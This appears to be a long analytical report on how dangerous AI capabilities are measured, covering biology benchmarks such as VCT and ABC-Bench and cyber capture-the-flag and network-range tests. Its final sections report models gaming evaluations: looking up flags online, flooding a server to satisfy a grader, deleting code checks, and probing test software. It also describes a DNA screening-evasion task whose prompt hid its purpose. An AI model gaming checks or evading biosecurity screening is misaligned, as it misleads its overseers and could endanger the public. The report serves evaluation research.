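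Repeated failure is weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Kim and colleagues sampled 256 answers per problem, and a problem with no successes could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%. At that rate, a user who made 100 attempts would have roughly a 70% chance of at least one success.

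### Long tasks and error correction

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if errors are independent and the model doesn't correct them. An evaluator who tested the steps separately would probably call this model reliable.

Error correction changes the result considerably. Suppose the model notices half of its mistakes and gets one more try at each of those steps, again with a 95% chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 97.4%. Its chance of completing the task rises to 59%, or to 95% if it notices every mistake. A user who spots errors, or a program that tests each step, has the same effect.

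Correction only works if repeating the step is safe. For example, an agent that is unsure whether a bill payment went through makes things worse if it ends up paying twice. In Lia and Dipta's test, agents mishandled the unclear error message in about half of the runs that contained it, usually by repeating the action without checking whether it had already gone through. In 41% of these cases, the action took effect twice.

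The 36% figure assumes that a model's mistakes are independent. If they occur together, for instance because the model either understands the whole task or misreads it from the start, its chance of finishing can be well above 36% with the same average success rate per step. Testers therefore can't predict how a model will do on a long task from its average score on separate steps, and have to run the whole task.

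### Testing with and without the facts

A model may fail a task because it lacks a fact it needs, because it has the fact but doesn't use it, or because it can't apply the fact even when the prompt supplies it. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking the model for the fact separately and by running the task with and without the fact in the prompt. For the cook's question, the fact is that sugar preserves jam by binding the water that microbes need.

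| States the fact when asked | Gives good advice unaided | Gives good advice when told the fact | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | The model lacks the fact but can use it. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model knows the fact but doesn't apply it without a prompt. |
| Yes | No | No | The model can't apply the fact, or needs a different kind of help. |

O'Brien and colleagues made part of this comparison when they gave their filtered models an open-book test on biology close to hazardous knowledge. They wanted multiple-choice questions that non-experts would find hard without the source paper's abstract (closed-book) and trivial with it (open-book).

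Because the filtered models did well when given the abstracts, their closed-book failures must have come mainly from missing facts. A tester who ran only the closed-book version might have concluded that the models could not handle the topic.

The open-book result shows that missing facts are easy to replace, but not that the filtered models could have carried out a procedure with them. Because the abstract made each question trivial, models had to find a fact and match it to an option, which is a modest kind of use. A comparable test would give a model a passage about sugar and jam and ask what the sugar binds. Telling the cook where to store her jars takes a further inference, which a model could fail to make even if it answered the first question correctly.

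O'Brien and colleagues also caution that the model may add little, because a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. This objection is strong when the document is clear and the reader knows the field, but weaker when the user can't understand the document or doesn't know which of a thousand documents to read.

Any claim that a model is incapable should therefore state what the model had access to. A filtered model that scores at chance without documents may still help someone who pastes in a paper or connects it to a search engine. If people can download the model, the claim also has to cover further training. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models kept them from answering the open-book questions, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model on biology text and supplied the abstract.

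### Hazardous and harmless subjects

Of these experiments, only the closed-book and open-book comparison used a field close to a hazardous one. The define-then-use test covered poetry, game theory and psychology, and the later studies of stating and acting covered mathematics, markets, investing and social reasoning. Lia and Dipta's complications include attempts to mislead an agent, but the tasks are everyday errands. Kim and colleagues measured repeated attempts on mathematics problems. Ivanov and Volkov did vary the layout of WMDP's biology items, but their changes also made the questions harder, so the drops in score are difficult to interpret.

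The studies on harmless tasks are good evidence that a model can state something correctly and still fail to use it correctly. They don't show how large this gap is in biology, chemistry or computer security, or which models have it.

To check whether a model can use the concepts it defines, testers could apply the define-then-use design to proxy knowledge, so that the test doesn't produce anything dangerous. Classification is the easiest part to adapt, because the model only has to say whether an ordinary laboratory example fits a concept. Generation and editing need more care because the model writes new material, which could be hazardous if the concept is poorly chosen.

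## Laboratory troubleshooting questions

Some benchmarks already test how well models apply knowledge close to hazardous biology. Each question describes a failed experiment, and the model has to identify the cause or the best next step. In a harmless version, a baker's dough doubled in size within an hour in a warm kitchen, then sank when she slashed it and baked into a flat loaf. A factual question would be what gas yeast produces. To explain the flat loaf, a model has to work out which facts about dough matter and apply them.

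Troubleshooting questions come closer to testing functional capability, because people who need help in a laboratory often have a result they don't understand. But the question writer has already picked out the relevant details. In a question about flat bread, for example, the writer might mention that the kitchen was warm and the dough rose quickly, whereas a beginner might report only that the bread was flat.

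SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, partly accepts this objection in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI models can take a beginner to the point where they get stuck. That is plausible, but a person who is stuck may still leave out the detail that matters. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone.

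### Tacit knowledge and manual skill

Designers of troubleshooting tests often aim to measure tacit knowledge, which is roughly what practitioners know that isn't in textbooks. SecureBio says it is found in lab meetings and hallway conversations. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) describe it as knowledge that is hard to put into words and note that definitions vary.

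A written question can test tacit knowledge only if someone can put that knowledge into words, and some of it goes into words quite well. An experienced cook can tell a beginner to stop folding egg whites into a batter while a few white streaks remain, even if the recipe doesn't mention it. But the hand movement that keeps the air in is a manual skill, and someone who has read a perfect description of it may still flatten the batter. Ho and Berg call this physical kind somatic tacit knowledge.

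Written tests cover only the knowledge people can put into words. That knowledge still matters, because a beginner with no experienced colleague could get it from a model. SecureBio suggests that models have pieced it together from papers, online forums and patents. If so, much of what virologists thought of as tacit was already written down in scattered places.

### How experts wrote the Virology Capabilities Test

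The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT; Götting et al., 2025) covers virology methods that could be used for good or harm, and closely related methods. SecureBio developed it with a fellow non-profit, the Center for AI Safety. The test excludes general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six. They submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with authors and reviewers unaware of each other's identity. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web searches, and SecureBio removed those they got right. This left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

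The trial with non-experts mainly removed questions whose answers are easy to look up. It may also have removed some whose wording gave the answer away, but only if the non-experts noticed the cue. Ovcharov's legal exam showed how many cues can remain for a stronger test-taker to find.

### Scoring several statements at once

Testers can present VCT questions in several formats. SecureBio recommends the multiple-response format, in which each item has four to ten statements and the model must select every true one and no false one. There is no partial credit. An item about the flat loaf might include these statements:

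- i. The dough probably rose for too long at that temperature.
- ii. A shorter rise would probably help next time.
- iii. The yeast must have been dead.
- iv. A longer bake will always restore a loaf's height.

Statements i and ii are true. A model that selects only statement i scores zero, just like one that selects iii and iv.

When a question asks for every true statement in a list of four, a model that guesses at random on each statement has a (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, chance of getting them all right. With ten statements, the chance is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. On an ordinary four-option question, it is 25%. Elimination is also less useful when any number of statements can be true, because rejecting some doesn't prove that the others are true.

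The individual statements can still contain cues to the answer. Statements iii and iv contain "must" and "always", which are common in false exam statements because absolute claims are easy to contradict. Statements i and ii are cautious and support each other, so anyone who accepts one will probably accept the other. A reader could therefore select the right pair without knowing what happened to the loaf.

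Such cues don't have to be perfect to raise a score. If the wording lets a model judge each statement correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting an item with *n* statements right is *p*ⁿ:

| Accuracy per statement | 4 statements | 7 statements | 10 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 41% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 66% | 48% | 35% |

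A model that could correctly judge 80% of statements from their wording alone would get about a fifth of seven-statement items right without reading the scenario. There is no evidence that VCT's wording reveals this much, but the low odds of getting an item right by random guessing don't rule it out.

SecureBio's account of VCT doesn't include a choices-only test, in which a model sees the statements but not the scenario. Neither do two recent reports that give VCT scores, Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Readers therefore can't tell how much cues in the statements contributed to those scores.

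The multiple-response format lowers scores. Meta has a private set of questions about laboratory work with organisms that resemble dangerous ones but are less harmful. Four open models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the questions with one correct answer, and between 28.7% and 42.2% on those with several correct answers. The two groups contain different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

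A harder format isn't necessarily more realistic. Ho and Berg point out that models scored lower on VCT in the multiple-response format than when they answered in their own words. A virologist asking for advice needs to know the likely cause of a problem, and often doesn't need correct verdicts on ten separate statements.

Scoring can also go wrong for trivial reasons. In the software Reflection AI used, models were supposed to replace a placeholder that began with a dollar sign with their answer. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the software would have treated their answers as missing if Reflection AI had not removed it before scoring. Reflection AI did not count refusals separately on VCT, so they counted as wrong answers.

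### The expert baseline and later scores

Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT, each answering questions selected to match their declared areas of expertise. They had not written or reviewed those questions, according to the opinion article *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

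Matching the questions to the experts makes the comparison harder for models, but barring the experts from consulting colleagues makes it easier. By SecureBio's own account, a virologist would normally consult colleagues about a failed experiment. The baseline therefore represents an expert working alone for at most half an hour.

The answer key also affects the baseline. Each answer is what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concludes that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. SecureBio also found that models consistently disagreed with the key on a few questions, so some of its answers may be wrong. A model that beats the experts agrees with the reviewed answers more often than they do, which is good evidence of useful knowledge but doesn't show that the model would get better results in a laboratory.

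In SecureBio's early results, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It outscored 94% of the virologists when compared with each on the questions that expert had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert.

SecureBio's July 2026 version of the test has 279 questions. Reflection AI ran 13 open models three times each on the 107 questions that don't need an image. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Inkling 1T scored 55.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Reflection AI's own Beam each scored 52%. Experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. These models' lead over the experts is far too large to be luck, but GLM-5.2's 4.4-point lead over Beam is only about five questions.

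The 2026 scores don't show how closed models do on the new version, or how any model handles the questions with images. They also aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because o3 was tested on the older version with its images.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap between models and experts look wider than the difference in their knowledge. If every item had seven statements and errors were independent, a score of 21.1% would correspond to judging 80% of the statements correctly, and a score of 56.4% to judging 92% correctly. These figures are only illustrative, because items vary in length and errors probably cluster, but they suggest that the experts knew a good deal more than their score implies.

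### Finding errors in protocols

A protocol is a written laboratory procedure. For ProtocolQA, part of a 2024 set of biology research tasks called LAB-Bench, Laurent and colleagues changed or removed a step in published protocols. Each question describes the result of following the flawed protocol, and the model chooses a correction from a list. A similar question about cooking might give a jam recipe with too short a boiling time and ask why the jam won't set.

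AI Frontiers reports that o3 scored 78% on ProtocolQA and experts averaged 79%. A correct answer shows that a model can recognise the right correction in a list. But a model that has memorised the published protocol could spot the altered step by comparison, without working out why the experiment failed.

OpenAI turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into short-answer questions, graded by GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that an expert at the 80th percentile scored 54% on this version, 25 points below the average expert's score on the multiple-choice version. The experts and the questions may have differed between the two versions, but proposing a correction seems to be much harder than recognising one, even for experts.

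Wallace and colleagues also trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to find errors that o3 had inserted into protocols from the internet. The model still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols.

BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024) also removes the answer options. Its protocols contain both harmless changes and mistakes that would make an experiment fail, and Meta explains that a model has to find the mistakes and ignore the rest. Remembering the original protocol is therefore less useful, because a model that flags every difference will also flag the harmless ones. Another model grades the answers.

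Experts averaged 38% on BioLP-bench, and o4-mini scored 34%, according to AI Frontiers. Meta's four open models scored between 12.5% and 25%. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 24% for Amazon's model. The paper describes the benchmark as a test of generating plans, but the benchmark asks models to find a fault in an existing protocol, which doesn't show that they could write a sound one.

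Ho and Berg raise two problems with ProtocolQA. Errors that a test designer inserts may not resemble the ones people make, and someone with harmful intentions could look up the correct protocol. Both problems also apply to BioLP-bench, at least where the original protocols are public.

For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online. They then described what would happen if someone did a step wrong, concentrating on physical steps such as breaking up a tissue sample. The errors are still invented, but by people who have carried out the procedure. The final set has 52 protocols with three questions each, and 12 other experts answered one question per protocol to provide a baseline.

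*K-Bench* (2026) describes another approach, BenchBench-Protocol, a benchmark from the software company Benchling that draws its tasks from edits scientists made to published protocols. These tasks have no clear answer key, because an edit shows what one scientist preferred, and the original might have worked too.

The successor to LAB-Bench also moves away from multiple choice, which *LABBench2* (2026) says the original used to make grading easier. *K-Bench* reports that the new version has free-response tasks. In *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), the study's own system scored highest of nine on the newer ProtocolQA2, with 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro with tools scored 62%.

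### Tests of pathogen work, molecular biology and obscure knowledge

SecureBio has two other tests in the same multiple-response format as VCT, but without images. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The expert reference scores are 33% and 31%, respectively. According to Reflection AI, both scores are above the median for expert biologists who answered questions in their own fields.

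All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat both references, scoring 43.2% to 59.3% on molecular biology and 48.3% to 61% on human pathogens. Beam came eighth on molecular biology but first on pathogens, so a model's rank on general laboratory knowledge may not match its rank on more hazardous subjects. However, the top five models on the pathogen test were within one percentage point, or one question, of one another.

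OpenAI also has an unpublished multiple-choice set on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions span the stages of creating a biological threat. Wallace and colleagues explain that finding an answer may require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Such answers are obscure, but they aren't tacit in Ho and Berg's sense if one researcher could tell them to another in a sentence.

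The expert baseline for this set is 80%, calculated by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question. A consensus usually scores higher than a typical individual, so this figure isn't comparable with the averages for VCT or ProtocolQA. Wallace and colleagues tried the same method on models, taking the most common of several answers, but the models' scores did not improve. This suggests the models' errors were mostly consistent rather than occasional. Because the questions are private, outsiders can't run a choices-only test on them.

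| Test | What a correct answer shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | The model can judge a list of statements about a virology problem that an expert has described. | Noticing the problem, giving advice without a list, and manual skill |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | The model knows practical details of work with pathogens of concern. | Interpreting images, planning a whole project, and manual skill |
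| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | The model can troubleshoot routine laboratory methods on paper. | Knowledge specific to dangerous organisms, and carrying out the methods |
| ProtocolQA | The model recognises the correction for an inserted error. | Proposing the correction unaided, and handling errors that arise in practice |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | The model can propose the correction itself. | Handling errors that arise in practice, and writing a protocol |
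| BioLP-bench | The model can tell a serious mistake from a harmless change. | Diagnosing a fault from real observations, and writing a protocol |
| OpenAI's tacit knowledge set | The model picks an obscure answer from a list. | Supplying the answer without the list, and manual skill |

### Epoch AI's comparison of the benchmarks

Ho and Berg argued in June 2025 that VCT was substantially more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. VCT targets practical knowledge relevant to producing viruses, whereas LAB-Bench covers published information about biology in general. They thought many WMDP items resembled questions from a science quiz, possibly because its designers built it for research on unlearning. VCT was also the only one of the three that models had not largely saturated, so its scores could still distinguish between models.

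Anthropic had described VCT as saturated because models had passed the expert baseline. Ho and Berg disagreed because the best score was then 43.8% and errors in the answer key were unlikely to affect half the questions. The 2026 scores above 55% fit their view and suggest that a benchmark can still distinguish between models long after they outperform experts, although these scores come from a revised set of questions.

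They preferred VCT, but with reservations. Like Li and colleagues, they took a low score as a good sign but found a high one very hard to interpret, because benchmarks almost always leave out complications of real work. They gave somewhat more weight to models beating experts on VCT, but still doubted that multiple-choice or similar tests could show that a model would help an amateur.

A low score is better evidence of weak ability on ordinary multiple choice than in VCT's recommended format, where a model must judge every statement in an item correctly to get credit. A model could judge four statements in five correctly and still score about 21% on seven-statement items. Someone who asked that model one question at a time might get good advice most of the time.

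Ho and Berg also describe two obstacles that written tests barely cover, manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They think sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, because expert discussions of the risks from synthetic viruses don't treat it as far more important than other obstacles. Even so, they expect that finding out how much it matters will require trials in which people do the physical work.

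## Tasks graded by whether the result works

A tester can have the model make something, such as a script, a design or an exploit, instead of marking a written answer. An exploit uses a software flaw to make a program do something its owner doesn't want. A program or a laboratory then checks whether what the model made works.

Suppose a cafe wants a program that scales its jam recipe to any weight of fruit. A tester who grades by execution runs the model's program on ten weights of fruit and compares the ingredient quantities with known correct values. The model has no multiple-choice answers to compare, and a confident explanation earns no marks. But the tester learns only about what the check covers. If all ten weights are under five kilograms, a program that fails on larger batches will still pass.

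### ABC-Bench

In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), most of them at SecureBio, apply this approach to biology. Their benchmark has three agentic tasks:

- Fragment Design: design short pieces of DNA that a commercial supplier can make and that join into a given longer sequence
- Screening Evasion: get an order past the checks that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous sequences
- Liquid Handling Robot: write code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure for joining DNA

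The tasks represent some, but not all, of the steps on a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence. The researchers did not publish the prompt for the screening task.

Models can run code and use biology software while they work. A program checks the submission against fixed criteria, such as whether the fragments join into the target sequence or whether the robot script measures out the right volumes. Meeting some criteria earns partial credit. Each model attempted each task 10 times, and the averages leave out refused attempts.

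For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in the field, and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. Nine to 13 of them attempted each task.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
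| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (over half refused) | over 90% refused | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (over half refused) | all refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (over half refused) | all refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | all refused | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

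Liu and colleagues conclude that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For the screening task, this conclusion is based on the four models that usually answered. Three others refused every time and Claude Opus 4 refused nearly every time, although the researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose.

Seven of the 12 experts must have scored about zero on Fragment Design, where the expert mean was 0.33. Kimi K2.5's 0.75 beat 58% of the experts, or seven people, and Qwen3.5's 0.76 beat 92%, or eleven, so four experts must have scored about 0.75. The remaining expert must have scored 1, because even a perfect score did not beat theirs. These five scores add up to about 4, which is the total for 12 people with a mean of 0.33, leaving about zero for the other seven. A similar calculation for the screening task puts seven of the 13 experts close to zero.

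The median expert was therefore very easy to beat on at least two of the tasks. Most experienced molecular biologists can design DNA fragments, so the format is a more likely cause of the low scores. Liu and colleagues note that an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, whereas the benchmark framed the task as a programming problem. They corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code before scoring it, but other programming mistakes remained. The results are good evidence that models can do these tasks as programming problems, but weaker evidence that models know more about designing DNA than the biologists do.

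Partial credit also makes the scores harder to interpret. A robot script that measures the right volumes but puts the liquid in the wrong place earns some marks, even though it doesn't assemble any DNA. A mean of 0.90 could come from a model that writes a perfect script nine times in ten, or from one that makes the same small mistake every time. For a safety decision, the share of attempts that met every criterion would be more useful.

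The standard errors give some indication of which case applies. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task with a standard error of 0.14. Over 10 runs, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.44, close to the 0.53 that would result if half the runs scored 1 and half scored 0. Sonnet 4 probably wrote some very good scripts and some very bad ones, so a user who could try several times would do better than the average suggests.

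### Tasks without a published procedure

Scientists have published detailed instructions for designing DNA fragments, and the robot's manufacturer has published its programming commands. Liu and colleagues say no published procedure exists for the screening task. Of the four models that usually answered, three had their lowest score on that task, and Qwen3.5 scored equally low on the robot task. The researchers conclude that models apply established methods well but are weaker at using their knowledge creatively.

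That is plausible, but the screening task may simply be harder. It includes most of the requirements of Fragment Design and adds others, so a model has more ways to lose marks. The experts found it about as difficult as the robot task, which counts against this explanation, though their scores may reflect their programming skill more than their knowledge of biology. The comparison also excludes the models that refused, including the two newest from Anthropic.

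Whatever the reason for the lower scores, success on a task without a published procedure is better evidence of functional capability than success on a task with one. A model that has memorised a hundred strawberry jam recipes can produce a sound one without understanding preservation, but to work out how to preserve a fruit that no recipe covers, it must apply some of what it knows. By this reasoning, Gemini's 0.78 on the screening task is more informative than its 1.00 on the robot task.

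### The laboratory check

A script that passes in simulation might still fail on a real robot. Liu and colleagues tested this with o4-mini-high, OpenAI's o4-mini model set to reason at length. They gave it the instructions for a commercial DNA assembly kit and webcam photographs of the robot's work surface, and told it which containers held which materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the script.

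A human assistant then tried to run the script. If the robot's software rejected it, the assistant gave the model the error message and asked for a revision. The usual problem was a wrong name for a piece of equipment or a wrong command for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed such errors in one try. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence.

This success rate was higher than in the simulated version. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model did not always check its work thoroughly in simulation, even though it had the manufacturer's simulation software. In the laboratory, the assistant kept returning the script until it ran, so the model couldn't skip this step. If they are right, the simulated score partly measured how thoroughly the model checked its work. Someone with a real robot would see the same error messages, so the simulated score would understate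 what that person could achieve.

There are other possible reasons. The laboratory version used a different model of robot and a kit with its own instructions and test DNA. It was also graded on the DNA it produced, whereas the simulation required correct volumes. A slightly wrong volume doesn't necessarily ruin the product. The study doesn't separate these explanations.

Three successes in three attempts is also a small sample, so the true success rate could be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.05^(1/3)). The robot took over measuring and moving liquids, but people still did the manual work around it. The experiment shows that a model's code can work in a real laboratory, but it provides little evidence about the manual skill that Ho and Berg discuss.

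### From cyber questions to capture-the-flag challenges

Computer security suits grading by execution particularly well, because the whole task can take place on a computer. A model only has to pick an answer to each of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but in a capture-the-flag challenge it has to get into a system. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, behind a security weakness. The model has to find and exploit the weakness to reach the flag, and a program checks the string it submits.

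Guessing almost never works in this format. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US standards agency NIST and evaluates AI models, looked for guessing in its logs from Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that all 14 models in the analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and that none ever succeeded.

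The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of about 95 such challenges, ranging from tasks for people with little security experience to tasks for experts with ten years or more. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a later comparison, with GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%.

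These tests are now close to saturation. The set AISI uses to track progress has six tasks that would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a deliberately low limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

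### Simulated networks

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one skill. A real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unsuccessful attempts must have averaged about 18. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished it in six of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before, in three of 10 attempts,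 which makes real improvement more likely.

The number of completed steps shows how far a model got, but not what stopped it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) notes that a model may lack the skill for a particular step or may be unable to sustain a long plan. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure doesn't show how well it would attack industrial equipment.

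The same study shows why testers can't replace ranges with short challenges. On the short challenges, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a less capable model. But AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

Progress since then has been fast. *AgentCyberRange*, which presented an open collection of ranges in June 2026, concluded that frontier systems could not yet reliably carry out attacks from start to finish. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

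In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder range with stronger security.

| Model | Range | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
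| GPT-5.6 Sol (December 2026) | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra (December 2026) | Zero Energy | every completed run |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The figure of 12 comes from Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours in the title, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

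Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. When a designer plants weaknesses in a network, the model has to find a solution that somebody already knows, much as a troubleshooting question contains the details its author thought relevant. The designers of Zero Energy had tried to secure the network and did not know of a way in. AISI says that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which is very different from recognising a correct answer.

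### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, who in a real company might notice an attack and shut it down. A model also isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so it doesn't need to avoid detection. It starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but that the test couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

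Zero Energy closes some of these gaps. Its machines have automated protection, but nobody responds to an attack, and one important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network is small and has no real users. A setup mistake also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, so they skipped part of the intended challenge.

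The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable as a statement about elicitation, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve the results. But the findings are not necessarily a floor for performance against a real company, because the models might do considerably worse against a network with a security team.

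The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-secured organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so ranges don't always make an attack easier than it would be in practice. An old system that nobody has updated for years may be an easier target than anything in Zero Energy.

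Adding defenders would answer part of the question. The research organisation RAND recommends this in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and AISI plans to do so. But scores would be harder to compare, because each would depend on the defenders' skill as well as on the model.

### Shortcuts in executed tasks

A working result doesn't guarantee that a model used the ability the task was meant to test. CAISI searched its logs with an AI tool, had people check what it flagged, and found two kinds of shortcut. In solution contamination, a model obtains information about the answer that it wouldn't have in the real situation. In grader gaming, a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

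Cybench suffers from solution contamination because people often publish walkthroughs after hacking competitions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did. Models also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file.

In CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server's software, and the scoring program checks for an effect, such as the server no longer responding. Several models gamed this check by causing the effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for instance, flooded a server with data until it stopped working. On CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified, which has 498 software repair tasks, o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special cases that would be unlikely to work as real repairs.

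Five tasks out of 498 is only 1%, and CAISI says successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. Attempts were much more common. The low success rate is somewhat reassuring about these scores, but that rate depends on how well testers have closed the loopholes. CAISI's tool may also have missed some cases of cheating.

Transcript review is less able to detect memorisation, because a model whose training data included a walkthrough may go straight to the right steps without looking anything up. One solution is to test models on weaknesses that nobody has published. The security company Irregular does this in FrontierCyber, a set of tests on real software and devices with no planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's study with OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some challenges can be solved with known flaws, but Astra also found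 several new flaws, which it can't have memorised.

FrontierCyber's difficulty levels are less convincing. Astra solved 30% of the challenges labelled medium and 39% of those labelled hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was between 14% and 17% at the easy, medium and hard levels. Irregular predicted the difficulty in advance, but its predictions don't match the models' success rates at these levels, so it is not yet accurate to describe either model as able to solve hard challenges. Neither model solved a challenge at the highest level, which is some evidence that those challenges are harder.

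Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, also tried to cheat on some of the cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task and probed the testing software for the answer.

It isn't clear whether better models cheat more. AISI found no such trend. But NIST describes earlier work in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and more capable models generally cheated more on them. The two results are compatible, because a model that can solve a task honestly has less need for a loophole.

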